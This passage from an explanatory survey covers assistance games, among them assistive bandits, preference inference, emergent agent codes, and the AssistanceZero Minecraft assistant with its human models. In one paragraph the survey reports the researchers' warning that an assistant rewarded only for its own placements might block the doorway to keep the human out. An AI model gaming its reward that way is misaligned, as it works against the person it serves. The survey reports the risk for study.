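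Woodward and colleagues hoped that limiting the players to physical movement would keep their signals intelligible to people. That may help, but networks can also make codes out of physical actions. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), a cooking game, agents that trained together signalled by putting an ingredient on the middle counter. With unfamiliar partners, they stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. Relabelling may not always be enough either. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) found that networks using messages to steer a vehicle learned codes that were "individually excellent and jointly unreadable". The messages mixed information about where the goal was with information about how to steer, and no relabelling tried made one pair's code work for another pair.

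Woodward and colleagues suggested training each assistant with many partners. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, trained agents in layers, pairing each new agent with frozen partners from the layer below. They proved that arbitrary signals can't arise if the bottom layer has none and each new agent can learn to work perfectly with several different partners and does so. A code that only one partner understood would fail with the others. In their test with 25 people, agents trained this way had a higher success rate than agents trained with earlier methods.

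Another solution is to train the person's stand-in separately from the helper. In *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them*, Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2021) first trained agents to walk to different goals, then trained a helper to decide whether to open a shortcut through a wall. The helper's average score was −4.82 when it couldn't watch an agent beforehand, −4.66 when it could, and −4.48 when it was told the goal. The walking agents didn't know the helper existed, which prevented the two from inventing a code but also prevented the agents from trying to teach the helper.

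### A human who is still finding out

In the standard assistance game, the human fully knows $\theta$. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), she learns it from experience. In a multi-armed bandit, a player repeatedly chooses among $N$ options, or arms, whose average rewards $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_N$ are unknown at the start. In each round of the assistive version, the human asks for an arm, the assistant pulls that arm or a different one, and the human sees the reward. The assistant sees only her requests and its own choices.

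Alice's lunches can serve as an example. Every day she asks for a dish, the assistant orders one, and she finds out how much she likes it. The pair's regret after $T$ days is what they have lost by not always ordering the best dish,

$$\bar R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}),$$

where $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best dish and $a_t$ is the dish ordered on day $t$. A pair is consistent if its average regret per day falls to zero in the long run.

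Helping is easy if Alice already knows what she likes and merely slips sometimes. The assistant can order whatever she has asked for most often. Let $f_i$ be the chance that she asks for dish $i$, and $f^*$ the chance that she asks for the best one. Chan and colleagues proved that if $f^*$ is the largest of these, the total expected regret never exceeds

$$\sum_{i \ne *} \frac{\mu^* - \mu_i}{(\sqrt{f^*} - \sqrt{f_i})^2}.$$

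If two dishes differ by half a point and Alice names the better one 90% of the time, that limit is 1.25 points, no matter how many lunches she eats. In an ordinary bandit, where the player must learn from rewards, regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of $T$.

The same rule can fail if Alice is still learning. Suppose she knows that soup is worth 0.5 but has never tried the noodles, which are worth 1 on 80% of days and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.8. She tries the noodles on the first day out of curiosity, and after that she asks for whichever dish has the better average so far. The first bowl is bad with probability 0.2. If it is bad, she asks for soup on the second day, and the assistant, which settles ties by her latest request, orders it. She keeps asking for soup, which makes the assistant more confident, and she never gets another bowl of noodles that could change her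 mind. She loses an average of 0.3 points a day for ever. Chan and colleagues proved that this kind of trap makes the pair inconsistent.

The assistant can avoid the trap by exploring on her behalf. It can order each dish on a fixed schedule with ever longer gaps, such as noodles on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and otherwise order her most frequent request. She will eventually have eaten enough noodles to judge them properly, while the share of her lunches used for exploration shrinks toward zero. Chan and colleagues proved that this makes the pair consistent whenever she asks most often for the dish with the best average so far. The drawback is that the assistant must sometimes bring her dishes she didn't ask for.

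A person who learns badly alone can be very easy to help. Suppose every dish is either good or bad on a given day, and Alice follows "win-stay, lose-shift", which means she asks for the same dish again after a good lunch and a random different one after a bad lunch. Alone, she never settles on the best dish, so her regret grows in proportion to time. But the assistant can infer from each request whether the last lunch was good. It can therefore run the best available bandit algorithm as if it observed the rewards directly, and the pair achieves the lowest possible regret.

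More generally, her requests have to contain enough information to identify the best dish. If the assistant's chance of ordering a worse one on day $t$ is at most $f(t)$, then the requests so far must carry at least

$$(1 - f(t)) \log_2 N - 1$$

bits about which dish is best. With four dishes and a 10% error rate, that is 0.8 bits.

### Help that makes things worse

Chan and colleagues trained recurrent networks with PPO to find good assistants for particular kinds of human. At each step, the network takes in the last arm it pulled and the human's new request, and it outputs a probability for each arm. Its memory must track both $\theta$ and what the human has learned. Each game had four arms that gave a reward of 0 or 1, and it lasted 50 rounds.

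Chan and colleagues trained one network for each of six kinds of simulated human. Five of these humans learn as they go, and the sixth already knows $\theta$ but picks at random 10% of the time. The table compares two assistants for each human, one trained for that kind of human and one trained for the human who already knows $\theta$. Each number is the change in total reward compared with having no assistant, so a gain of 1 means 1 point less regret.

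| Human | How she chooses | Correct model | Assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$-greedy | Best average so far, but at random 10% of the time | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Repeats a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | Picks each arm as often as she thinks it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | Favours arms that might be very good, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
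| Gittins index | Close to the best possible learner | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Already knows | Best arm, but at random 10% of the time | +1.46 | +1.46 |

An assistant that did what the human asked would score 0 in every row. An assistant that assumed the human already knew what she wanted did worse than that with four of the five learners. The exception was the upper-credible-limit human, a model that other researchers had designed to imitate people.

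With the correct model, the win-stay, lose-shift human and her assistant had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. Judging from the table, her regret was about 7 alone and about 9 with the assistant that ignored her learning. The Gittins human did slightly worse with an assistant than alone, even when it had the correct model, because she had almost nothing to gain and training finds only an approximately optimal assistant.

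The harm starts with bad inference. In a separate test, Chan and colleagues used Bayes' rule to estimate $\theta$ from a human's first five choices. They scored each estimate by the log probability density it assigned to the true values, on a scale where the uniform prior scores 0. For the $\varepsilon$-greedy human, the correct model scored 0.49, while the model that left out learning scored −0.23, which is worse than ignoring her choices and keeping the prior.

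An assistant trained with a human who learns may still fail to help one who learns differently. The $\varepsilon$-greedy human gained only from the assistant trained for her. That assistant helped all four of the weaker learners, while the one trained for the Gittins human helped only the upper-credible-limit human.

In another version, the assistant moves first and either pulls an arm itself or lets the human choose. It learned to start by trying the arms evenly, so that the human could see their rewards. It then let her choose for a while, and finally pulled the arm she seemed to favour. An assistant trained for a human who already knew $\theta$ skipped the first phase.

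All of these simulated humans were short programs. Lawrence Chan later wrote in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* that the main result was the trap for people who are still learning, but that the setting may have been too simple to be interesting. Chan thought an application to real human data would have made the paper much stronger, partly because it isn't obvious how to build a model of learning into a practical algorithm.

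Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, had run a related study in which 52 people chose among six slot machines while a program suggested which to play. The program could use the payouts, so it had no hidden reward to infer, but the results show how people respond to advice. Two of the programs performed almost equally well alone, with regrets of 22 and 23 (lower is better), but people did 6 points better with the first. A third program had a regret of 36 alone, and people did about as well with it as with the one that had a regret of 23. People switched to the suggested machine in only about 4% of decisions. The advice mostly affected which machines they chose later, so an assistant designed on the assumption that people immediately accept or reject each suggestion would misestimate its own effect.

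### What someone wants and how well she pursues it

Once Alice has given up on noodles, she asks for soup every day, just as she would if she liked soup better. The assistant can tell the two cases apart by ordering noodles again and seeing whether her requests change. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that experiments like this can't identify preferences in general, because even an observer who knows what someone would do in every possible situation can't deduce what she wants.

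This model describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The observed policy could come from a person who wants nothing, with a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is. It could also come from a planner that always picks the best immediate action, with a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. Reversing both that planner and that reward gives the same policy, but for a person who wants the opposite and always picks the worst action.

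A drinks machine with two buttons gives a small example. The left button gives tea and the right one coffee, and Alice presses left on 88% of mornings. Suppose her chance of pressing left is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta\Delta + k)}},$$

where $\Delta$ is how much more she values the left-hand drink, $\beta$ is how reliably she acts on her preference, and $k$ is a habit of pressing left. However long the assistant watches, it learns only that $\beta\Delta + k = 2$.

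| Explanation | $\beta$ | $\Delta$ | $k$ | What she wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers tea and chooses fairly reliably | 2 | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Hardly cares but chooses very reliably | 20 | 0.1 | 0 | Tea, slightly |
| Acts purely from habit | 0 | Anything | 2 | Unknown |
| Prefers coffee but has a strong habit | 2 | −1 | 4 | Coffee |
| Prefers coffee and tends to choose badly | −2 | −1 | 0 | Coffee |

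If each drink could be worth anything from −1 to 1, always bringing tea could lose her as much as 2 points. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1 point, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to extend this to longer tasks, where every policy risks at least half of the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't reveal what she wants. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour. An explanation in which the planner ignores reward needs hardly anything more, and neither does one in which she is rewarded for whatever she does. An accurate account would also have to specify the strength of each of her biases, so it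 is probably longer, though this is a conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the reward in that account adds only a couple of minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish what she wants from its opposite. The results all assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short.

People nevertheless judge each other's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions that observation alone could not have taught them, which they call normative assumptions. At the drinks machine, quite modest ones are enough:

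- If Alice has no habit and $\beta$ is positive, she prefers tea. The Boltzmann-rational model assumes both.
- If $\beta$ is also known to be 2, tea is worth exactly 1 point more to her. The size matters if asking her which drink she wants loses 0.2 points, since with a difference of only 0.1 it would never be worth asking.
- If the assistant knows what some other choices are worth to her, it can measure $\beta$ and $k$ for itself. Suppose both buttons give tea and she presses left 98% of the time. Her habit $k$ is then 4. Suppose she still presses left 88% of the time when the left-hand tea is cold, which makes it worth 1 point less. Then $\beta$ is 2, $\Delta$ is −1, and she prefers coffee.

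The last method assumes that her habit and her reliability are the same for every choice, and that cold tea is worth 1 point less to her. De Peuter and Kaski built an assistant that infers a person's reward and biases together while advising her, in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022). It can do so because the designers supply the possible biases, a prior over them and a formula for how each one affects her choices. Researchers can also learn parts of the human model from data, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result means they still need some assumption about which behaviour counts as a mistake.

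## AssistanceZero: planning with a learned guess at the goal in Minecraft

After choosing a human model, designers still have to find an assistant that works well with it. The first neural assistants had to distinguish between only a few possibilities, such as two kinds of fruit or the four arms of a bandit. Laidlaw and colleagues made a game in which the human wants a particular house, and tested whether deep reinforcement learning could still find a best response.

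### The Minecraft Building Assistance Game

The game takes place in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. Each of its 1,100 cells holds one of ten block types, including air. Only the human can see a blueprint of the house. At every step, each player can wait, move one cell, place a block or break one. Because a placement must specify a cell and a block type, there are over 20,000 possible actions. Most are invalid at any given moment because, for example, players can only reach nearby cells and can't break air. An episode ends when the house is finished or after 1,500 steps.

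The reward depends on the edit distance $d(s, \theta)$, the smallest number of placements and breaks that would turn the current state $s$ into the goal house $\theta$. Both players receive the amount by which this distance falls in a step:

$$R = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta).$$

A correct placement or break by either player therefore earns +1 for both, and an incorrect one earns −1. (The printed formula in the paper has the two terms the other way round, which contradicts its own description.)

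The goal houses come from a dataset of more than 2,500 houses built by crowdsourced players, which Facebook AI's *CraftAssist, a platform for collaborative AI bots in Minecraft* describes. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank the larger ones to fit into 9 × 8 × 8 cells and set some houses aside for testing. Their figure of more than $10^{400}$ goals counts all possible houses, so an assistant sees only a tiny fraction in training and has to rely on what houses have in common, such as level floors and straight walls.

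According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The largest game that Malik and colleagues solved had around $10^{10}$ states. The Minecraft grid can be filled in $10^{1100}$ ways, not counting the players' positions. The game is still made easier by the fact that some kinds of help require little knowledge of the goal. For example, once the human has marked out the edge of a foundation, the assistant can dig out the middle without knowing what the roof will look like.

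### Why PPO learned to do nothing

With the human model fixed, the assistant faces an assistance POMDP, and PPO with a recurrent network is a standard tool for POMDPs. Laidlaw and colleagues used a human model that imitates recorded players. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint, but the assistant it trained with the blueprint hidden gave no help.

The scoring explains part of this. A placement has a positive expected reward only if it is more likely than not to be right. An untrained network places blocks almost at random, so nearly all its placements lose a point. PPO therefore makes placing and breaking less likely, until the assistant builds little or nothing. It then has few chances to discover which placements would have been right.

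The reward is also noisy. Suppose the assistant places a correct block and the human then makes three mistakes. The total is −2, and PPO has only the total to learn from. Over enough games the human's contribution averages out, but the assistant may have stopped building by then. Even sensible guesses add noise, since a placement that is 70% likely to be right still loses a point 30% of the time.

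Laidlaw and colleagues tried three repairs, each added to the one before:

- Removing the network's memory raised the assistant's share of the house from 0% to 2.2%. This was a surprise, since a POMDP normally calls for memory.
- Rewarding the assistant only for its own placements and breaks removed the noise from the human's actions, and the share rose to 3.5%.
- An extra training signal compared each block the assistant placed with the type that belonged in that cell, so that the network learned something even from a wrong block in the right place. The share rose to 7.2%.

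Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the second repair "no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous". Each block the human places is a point the assistant can no longer earn, so an assistant that blocked the doorway to keep the human out could score more than one that worked beside her. The researchers raise this as a risk of the changed reward and don't report that their assistant did it.

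The researchers believe PPO struggled because it had to learn both what the human wants and how to help from one noisy signal. A test in their appendix complicates this explanation. They gave PPO a separate training signal for predicting the house, which should have taught it what the human wants. But the best version's share fell from 7.2% to 2.8%, and no recurrent version with the extra signal reached 1%. Evidently, the assistant also needed a better way to turn predictions into actions.

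### Four predictions and a search

AssistanceZero, Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. AlphaZero combines Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network that has two outputs, or heads. One suggests promising moves and the other estimates how good a position is. In chess, the search can look ahead because the rules determine the position after each move and who has won.

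In the Minecraft game the rules say what happens when somebody places a block, but they don't say what the human will do next or whether a block belongs in the house. AssistanceZero's network has two more heads to predict these. It takes in the history $h$ of states and actions so far, and from it the four heads produce:

- a policy $\pi^\phi(a^R \mid h)$, the probability of each assistant action, where $\phi$ stands for the network's weights
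- a value $\hat V^\phi(h)$, the discounted reward still to come
- a goal prediction $\hat p^\phi(\theta \mid h)$, the probability of each block type in each cell of the finished house
- a prediction $\hat p^\phi(a^H \mid h)$ of the human's next action.

The third head makes the huge number of possible goals manageable by predicting each cell separately. A probability for every possible house would need more than $10^{400}$ numbers, but ten probabilities for each of 1,100 cells come to 11,000. This simplification loses nothing when the search estimates the reward for a single action, because placing or breaking a block changes only one cell. However, it does lose the connections between cells. If a wall will be either two or three blocks high, the head can give every cell of the third row a 0.4 probability of being filled, but it cannot record that the cells will be either all filled or all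 empty.

To choose an action, the search runs a number of simulations. Each one goes as follows:

1. Starting from the real history, pick the assistant action that maximises

$$Q(h,a^R) + c\,\pi^\phi(a^R \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a^R)}.$$

2. Draw a human action from the fourth head's prediction.
3. Use the rules of the game to work out the next state, and add it and the two actions to the history.
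4. Estimate the reward for that step from the goal prediction.
5. Repeat until the simulation reaches a history that the search hasn't visited before. Run the network on it, then use its value estimate and the rewards along the way to update $Q$ for every action on the path.

$Q(h, a^R)$ is the average result of the simulations that took action $a^R$ at that point, and $N(h, a^R)$ counts those simulations. The second term of the formula favours actions that the policy head gives high probability but the search has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets the strength of this preference. After the last simulation, the assistant picks an action with probability proportional to $N^{1.5}$, so it usually takes the one the search visited most. Because there are over 20,000 possible actions, the search first chooses an action type, such as placing a block, and then a cell and a material.

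### One decision on a half-built wall

In an example with invented numbers, a stone wall is five blocks long and two high, and the human has moved away to lay the floor. The goal prediction gives each of the five cells above the wall a 0.4 probability of stone and 0.6 of air. The policy head assigns a probability of 0.6 to waiting and 0.2 to placing a stone in the third row.

The search tries waiting first because the policy head assigns it the higher probability. Each visit shrinks the exploration term for waiting, so within a few simulations the search tries placing the stone. The expected reward for placing it is $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$.

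The search then simulates the human's response. Assume that she always breaks a wrong stone on her next turn, and that she otherwise carries on with the floor. The fourth head should then predict a break with probability 0.6. After a simulated break, the network runs again on the longer history, and its probability for a third row drops to nearly 0. If she leaves the stone alone, the probability rises to nearly 1 for the other four cells, and the assistant can fill them for about a point each. She scores a point a turn whether she corrects the wall or lays the floor, so her own points don't affect the comparison. With a discount factor of 0.95, which Laidlaw and colleagues used, placing the first stone is worth

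$$-0.2 + 0.4\,(0.95^2 + 0.95^3 + 0.95^4 + 0.95^5) \approx 1.14.$$

Waiting is worth 0 if the human stays busy with the floor, so the search visits the stone more and more often, and the assistant places it.

The result depends on the search updating its belief within each simulated future. A planner that kept the probability at 0.4 throughout would value each of the five stones at −0.2 and never place one. The shortcut that Fern and colleagues used, usually called QMDP, makes the opposite error. It assumes that the height of the wall will become known whatever the assistant does, so it assigns no value to provoking a correction. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, who extended QMDP to two players, describe it as optimistic in general and rarely accurate for typical POMDPs.

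AssistanceZero avoids both errors because it averages over the possible houses at every simulated step, using a belief that takes into account what the simulated human has just done. Laidlaw and colleagues' appendix gives the estimated reward for a step as

$$\hat R = \sum_\theta R^H(s,a^H;\theta)\,\hat p^\phi(\theta \mid h') + \sum_\theta R^R(s,a^R;\theta)\,\hat p^\phi(\theta \mid h).$$

$R^H$ and $R^R$ are the parts of the reward that come from the human's action and the assistant's. The formula evaluates the human's action with the updated belief, at the new history $h'$, because her action is evidence about the blueprint. If she places a glass block, the blueprint probably has one there. It evaluates the assistant's action with the belief from before the step. The assistant has never seen the blueprint, so its action reveals nothing about it, and the earlier belief gives the same estimate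 on average without the noise from the randomly drawn human action.

Running the network again at $h'$ also captures the dependencies between cells that the goal prediction leaves out. For example, when the simulated human accepts one stone block in the third row, the network can raise the probability of stone across the whole row.

POMCP, the tree search that Malik and colleagues had adapted, instead draws one complete goal at the start of each simulation and keeps it fixed until the end. It can still account for the value of information, because its later choices depend on the history and not on the drawn goal. With perfect predictions, the two methods would agree on average. But AssistanceZero's predictions are learned, so they can be inconsistent. For example, the fourth head might predict that the human will break the stone, while the third fails to treat the break as a correction.

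The assistant can value information only over a limited horizon. With a discount factor of 0.95, a point 50 steps away is worth only 0.08 now. If the human took that long to come back and correct the wall, the first stone would be worth about −0.09, and the assistant would do better to wait, even though an episode can last 1,500 steps. The search is also shallow, with 100 simulations per decision in training and 20 in testing, each adding one new history to the tree. Benefits further off can affect the decision only through the value head.

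One of the behaviours that Laidlaw and colleagues show on video closely resembles the example. The assistant has built the stone walls one block too high. When the human breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant helps her break the rest. This shows that it learns from corrections, but not that it ever places a block to provoke one. Comparing it with a version whose search never updates its belief about the goal could test for that, but Laidlaw and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

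### Training the five terms

AssistanceZero learns from games against the human model. In each round of training, it plays 64 steps in each of 256 parallel games, choosing its actions by search. It stores the results, trains the network on a sample of recent play, and starts the next round with the new weights. Over a stretch of $n$ steps, the training minimises the average of a weighted sum of five terms,

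$$L(\phi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,\ell_i(t),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of the term $\ell_i$.

| Term | Formula for $\ell_i(t)$ | What it trains the network to do | Weight $w_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Policy | $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^{\text{MCTS}}_t \Vert \pi^\phi)$ | Recommend the actions that the search chose | 1 |
| 2. Value | $(\hat V^\phi(h_t) - G_t)^2$ | Predict the reward that followed | 0.01 |
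| 3. Reward parameters | $-\log \hat p^\phi(\theta \mid h_t)$ | Give the true house a high probability | 3 |
| 4. Previous prediction | $D_{\text{KL}}(\hat p^\phi \Vert \hat p_t)$ | Stay close to its earlier goal prediction, $\hat p_t$ | Rises from 0 to 30 |
| 5. Human action | $-\log \hat p^\phi(a^H_t \mid h_t)$ | Give the human's actual move a high probability | 1 |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. $\pi^{\text{MCTS}}_t$ holds the action probabilities that the search produced, and $G_t$ is the discounted reward the pair went on to earn.

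The third term uses the blueprint, which is available in the simulator, so the assistant gets a correct answer for every cell at every step, whether or not it has placed a block. An assistant that did nothing would still learn to predict houses, and could then use search to find which blocks were worth placing. This gives it a way out of the inaction that PPO got stuck in.

The fourth term counters a problem Laidlaw and colleagues found: the goal prediction tends to overfit to the houses it has seen most recently. A game can last 1,500 steps and contributes only 64 to each round, so the same 256 houses can supply new data for up to 23 rounds. During that time, the network can do well by memorising them. The fourth term penalises large differences between the network's current prediction for a stored history and the one it made before training on that history. Without this term, the assistant's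 share of the house was 18.1% instead of 25.2%, though both figures have margins of about 5 points.

MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, also learns to predict the consequences of its actions. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that it assumes the agent sees the whole state and that each action has only one possible outcome, and neither is true when a human with a hidden blueprint is also playing. *SkyNet* (2026) adapts MuZero to games with hidden information by treating the network's memory as an implicit belief. It adds heads that predict outcomes, to help the memory retain relevant information, and leaves the search unchanged. This is simpler than maintaining explicit beliefs, but AssistanceZero's goal prediction lets a designer see which house the assistant expects.

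### Results with a simulated human

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant in 1,000 games with houses it hadn't seen in training, alongside the human model it had trained with.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's placements and breaks | Assistant's share of the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
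| … and rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| … and with the extra signal for placing blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search in testing | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

AssistanceZero built more than a quarter of the house and saved the human 42 actions, or 21%. Most of what it built replaced work she would have done herself. The share of the house she built fell by 18 percentage points, and the total share completed rose by 9.

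In testing, the policy head did just as well without the search, so it must have learned by the end of training to make equally good decisions on its own. AssistanceZero's lead over PPO therefore doesn't come from extra computation at test time. Without the search, the finished assistant could also run on modest hardware. Twenty simulations per decision were already about the limit for real-time play on the graphics card Laidlaw and colleagues used.

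The training was less evenly matched. According to the appendix, AssistanceZero took about 8.2 million steps and ran 100 simulations for each, while PPO took about 4.9 million steps with no simulations. PPO might have improved with more games, although an assistant that has stopped building won't necessarily start again. Poor tuning is a less likely explanation, since the appendix lists 21 versions of PPO. Small differences between their scores don't mean much, because another run in the list, with the same changes as the 3.5% version in the table, scored 0.0%.

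Removing memory slightly improved PPO's performance, but it reduced AssistanceZero's share from 25.2% to −0.6%, which means that its mistakes outweighed its help. Perhaps PPO had never learned enough about the house for memory to be useful.

These results are for new houses but a familiar partner. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method with real players separately.

Other developers have since reused the system, including Gensyn, a company that runs a decentralised computing network. *Introducing BlockAssist* presents Gensyn's open-source Minecraft assistant, which has the same set-up. After a user finishes a building, the program trains a new version of the assistant on a recording of the build, so the data come from real players. Gensyn gives no figures for how well the assistant works, so the project shows that others can run the method but doesn't replicate the result. A package of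 the research code on PyPI (2025), the public index of Python software, was last released in October 2025.

### Other ways to learn from a belief

When there are few possible goals, a program can calculate its belief about the goal exactly and give it to the network as an input. *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2025) does this in a maze of 64 squares where a simulated human and an assistant have nine subtasks to complete between them. The first player to reach a subtask's square earns 100 points for the pair, and every step loses them 2. The assistant doesn't know which subtask the human is heading for, so it keeps a probability for each of the nine and uses Bayes' rule to update them from the human's movements. A Q-learning network takes 22 numbers as input: the nine probabilities, the players' positions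 and a record of the finished subtasks.

Lin and colleagues compared this network with three simpler assistants. One takes the action most likely to be right. Another treats its best guess about the human's subtask as certain. The third weighs each subtask by its probability, much as QMDP does. They also tested all four assistants with full knowledge of the human's subtask and with none.

| Assistant | Knows her subtask | Infers it | Has no information |
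|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues' network | 776.1 | 775.2 | 773.4 |
| Most probable action | 769.0 | 768.5 | 763.4 |
| Best guess at the subtask | 768.7 | 763.1 | 754.5 |
| Weighted by probability | 769.2 | 764.5 | 754.8 |

Lin and colleagues credit their network's lead to planning ahead under uncertainty, but judging by their figures, the planning seems to have contributed more than the treatment of uncertainty. The network is 10.7 points ahead of the probability-weighted assistant when both must infer the subtask and still 6.9 points ahead when both are given it, so its treatment of uncertainty can explain only about a third of the lead. The human's intentions also matter less here than in an assistance game, because all nine subtasks need doing whichever one she goes to next.

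An exact belief also needs a list of goals to assign probabilities to. *MindZero* (2026) sets a harder task, in which a helper must propose plausible goals from scratch at every step while someone assembles two blocks of particular colours. The paper stresses that a helper that is slow to recognise the goal has little left to contribute, while one that commits too early may have to undo its work.

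Another approach is to give the network the hidden quantity during training and replace it with an estimate afterwards. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, did this to train a drone-racing coach that decides how far to correct a learner's steering. They describe AssistanceZero's approach as a scalable way to solve assistance games, but couldn't use it. Coaching isn't an assistance game, because the learner wants a good lap now, while the coach wants her to fly well later without help. They trained the coach with PPO and gave the network the simulated learner's skill, which is the hidden quantity. With real learners, the coach used an estimate from its belief about their skill. In a study with 33 people, lap times fell by 27.9% on average after 40 minutes of practice, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other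 coaching methods.

In Minecraft, a designer could also train an assistant with PPO on known blueprints and then give it a predicted one. This might work, since PPO could build a house when given the blueprint, but the assistant would have had no reason during training to test a guess about the goal. It would build either all of the third row of the wall or none of it, depending on which house looked more likely.

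*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson et al., 2026) directly rewards a planner for seeking information. The planner steers people towards situations where different goals call for different actions, so a person's next action reveals their goal. It inferred goals earlier and more accurately than the paper's comparison methods. An assistance game needs no such bonus, and a designer who adds one has to decide how to weigh it against progress on the task. If the bonus were too large, the assistant would keep testing people when it should be helping them.

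Laidlaw and colleagues' main idea was to separate predicting the goal from choosing an action. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, found an advantage in joining the two. Their system helps a person steer a cursor or a robot arm by blending her command with an expert program's. A network trained with PPO sets the blend according to the full belief about her target, and the results of the steering also adjust how the system forms that belief. The system succeeded 81.5% of the time when they trained the belief first and then froze it, and 94.9% when they instead kept training it together with the steering. The frozen beliefs could be statistically accurate and still lead the system to mistime its help, for example by backing off in a narrow passage.

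This is evidence against strictly separating goal prediction from action training, but AssistanceZero separates them only partly. Its four heads share most of one network, so training for actions also shapes the features used to predict the goal. Joint training also has a drawback. If reward can change a belief, the belief is no longer purely an estimate of what the person wants, and it may become more confident than the evidence justifies because a confident belief is more useful for guiding actions.

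Twelve people tried the cursor version. They reached their targets 98.3% of the time with the system and 72.1% without it, and their average time fell from 8.4 seconds to 3.3. The system supplied about 28% of the control at the start of a movement, when the target was unclear, and about 74% later. Farhadi and colleagues also proved, under some assumptions, that the best level of help falls as uncertainty about the goal rises. Their proof averages the usefulness of the current action over the assistant's belief about the goal, but leaves out anything the assistant might learn from the person's response, which was the only reason to place the first stone on the wall.

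## Choosing a human model and testing with people

When an assistant learns only from simulated play, its performance depends on the quality of the human model it trains with, as Chan and colleagues' bandit experiments showed. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore built eight human models for their Minecraft game and compared them with recordings of real players.

### Eight simulated builders

The recordings cover 18 episodes with five people, who could see the blueprint of the house. In half the episodes, they each built alone. In the other half, an experienced Minecraft player who couldn't see the blueprint helped them. The two players could watch each other but not talk.

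Two of the models were trained without the recordings, using reinforcement learning to build a known house alone, one with PPO and the other with AlphaZero. The PPO model gets a bonus for varying its actions, which makes it roughly Boltzmann-rational. Three more models were trained by imitation to predict a recorded player's next action, one from the solo episodes, one from the assisted episodes and one from all 18.

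The last three models add search to each of the imitators, using a method called piKL. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed it for games such as chess, where networks that imitate strong players predict their moves well but play worse than they do. The search uses the same selection rule as AssistanceZero, with the imitated policy $\tau$ in place of the policy head. Its result is approximately the policy that solves

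$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_a Q(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\tau \,\Vert\, \pi).$$

The first term favours actions that earn reward, and the second penalises departures from what the imitator would do. The search constant $c$ sets the penalty's weight, $\lambda$. Suppose placing the next correct block is worth 1 point more than wandering off, and the imitator places it 20% of the time. The solution places it 22% of the time with $\lambda = 10$, 45% with $\lambda = 1$, and 92% with $\lambda = 0.1$.

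Laidlaw and colleagues measured each model's prediction error as cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the action a real player took. They also had each model build 1,000 houses alone.

| Human model | Error, player alone | Error, player with assistant | House built after 3 min | 10 min | 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
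| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitator, solo episodes | 2.11 | 2.15 | 8% | 30% | 58% |
| Imitator, assisted episodes | 2.13 | 2.06 | 10% | 40% | 71% |
| Imitator, all episodes | 1.89 | 1.99 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo episodes | 2.18 | 2.37 | 25% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted episodes | 2.25 | 2.29 | 26% | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all episodes | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
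| Real players | – | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-trained builders are too fast because their training removes the detours, pauses and mistakes of real players. They also predict human actions badly. If the errors use natural logarithms, as is standard, a model that spread its probability evenly over all 20,000 actions would score 9.9. The PPO builder does worse because it assigns high probability to moves that people don't make.

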